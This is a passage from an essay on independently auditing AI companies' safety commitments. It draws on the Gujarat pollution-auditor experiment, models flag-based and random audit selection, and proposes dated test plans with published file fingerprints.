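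An auditor who needs a company's next contract has a reason to please it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions every year. The system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet an audit often cost less than proper measurement would have, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

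Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. Half of the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
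3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements. Each had a 20% chance of such a back-check.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audit reports falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, often only just within it. Such false reports were 80% less likely under the new system, which implies a rate of about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a better choice of auditors can't explain the improvement.

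Actual pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. Less rigorous evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped. But certification and limits on repeat work were clearly not enough in Gujarat, and AVERI's proposal relies partly on similar safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also call for research into how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit.

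The Gujarat reforms would be harder to apply to AI. A technician can repeat a pollution reading in a day, but repeating an audit that took months would be very expensive. A second team could instead reread a random sample of the transcripts. Assigning auditors at random would also be harder, because few are qualified to audit AI. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest and pollution fell. The first result seems more likely to carry over to AI than the second, since Gujarat's regulator could close a plant and the White House accord has no penalties.

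Gallagher points out that even an honest auditor can't make up for weak rules, such as Anthropic's compliance framework. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also judge companies against regulations and industry best practices, which would partly avoid this problem. But where the industry has no agreed standard, the auditor would have to decide what counts as good practice, and a company could dispute that choice.

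### Using outside signs to choose what to audit

Outside signs are cheap to collect but ambiguous, while audits are more informative but slow and expensive. A sensible arrangement would use the signs to decide where to send the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar, with continuous automated monitoring, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and periodic audits of things that change slowly. Applied to promises, it could work like this:

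1. Outsiders publish the signs they will look for, then check every promise for them.
2. They ask the company to explain each sign they find, with documents.
3. Auditors investigate the cases that the documents don't settle.
4. They also audit some promises that showed no sign, chosen at random by someone other than the company.

Suppose companies have made 100 promises and broken 10, and that outside evidence flags 70% of the broken promises and 15% of the kept ones.

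| | Broken | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 13.5 | 20.5 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 76.5 | 79.5 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Auditing every flagged promise takes about 20 audits. If the auditors make no mistakes, they find 7 breaches and miss 3. Twenty audits chosen at random would find 2 on average, so using the signs to choose what to audit finds more than three times as many breaches.

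Two thirds of the flags are false, so a journalist who published the flagged cases as a list of broken promises would wrongly accuse a company 13 or 14 times. A flag is therefore a reason to ask the company a question. Asking before auditing also saves money. If documents cleared half of the false flags and none of the true ones, about 14 audits would find the same 7 breaches.

Auditing random unflagged promises finds fewer breaches on average than auditing flagged ones, because only 3.8% of unflagged promises are broken, compared with 34% of flagged ones. Moving 5 of 20 audits from flagged promises to random unflagged ones would reduce the expected number of breaches found from 6.8 to 5.3.

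That loss is worth accepting because companies will learn what attracts an audit. Suppose they hide the sign in two thirds of the breaches that used to show it. The signs would then flag only 2.3 of the 10 broken promises, and the share of unflagged promises that were broken would rise from 3.8% to 9.1%. Only audits of unflagged promises could reveal that rise. Auditors who looked only at flagged cases would see the number of breaches fall from 7 to about 2 and might conclude that companies were behaving better. With five audits of unflagged promises a year, detecting the change would take many years, so auditors would need to do more of them or combine results from several programmes.

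Random audits also give a company some reason to keep a promise when it knows how to hide a breach. With 5 random audits among 79.5 unflagged promises, the chance of discovering a hidden breach rises from zero to about 6%. This is still weak deterrence, since the penalty would have to be about 16 times what the company gained to deter the breach.

The 70% in the example also averages across very different promises. Outside signs would reveal almost every missing system card but hardly any case of poor security for model weights. Auditors should therefore choose more of their unflagged cases from promises that a company can break without leaving evidence outside.

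### What a company could publish in advance

A company can make later checks much cheaper by recording what it plans to do before it knows the results. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and independent verification. Australian energy suppliers had to do something similar when they filed substantiation statements estimating their savings from the carbon tax repeal. An AI company could publish:

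- **A dated test plan.** It would name the model version, the tests, the number of questions, the passing score and what the company will do if the model fails.
- **A fixed baseline.** This would be an earlier model's score on the same test, with the same grading. If the company later changed the test, it would run the earlier model on both versions.
- **Definitions of its key terms.** OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been much easier to settle if the company had specified which test results counted as "long-range autonomy".
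- **The people responsible.** An auditor who knows which official approves a release, and when, knows whom to interview and which records to request.

A company sometimes has a good reason to change a plan, such as a faulty test. It could publish a dated note explaining the change before it runs the new test. Outsiders could then tell a correction from an excuse invented after a bad result.

Some plans and results would help attackers if the company published them in full. It could instead publish a file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. If Google had tested its updated Deep Think mode before releasing it on 12 February 2026, it could have published a fingerprint of the results that day. An auditor who later received the file could have confirmed that the results existed by the release date, which the public documents don't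 show.

A fingerprint doesn't prove that a file's contents are true. A company could also publish fingerprints of ten test plans and later reveal only the one that suited it. To prevent this, the company should number every fingerprint in a public list and let the auditor open all the files.
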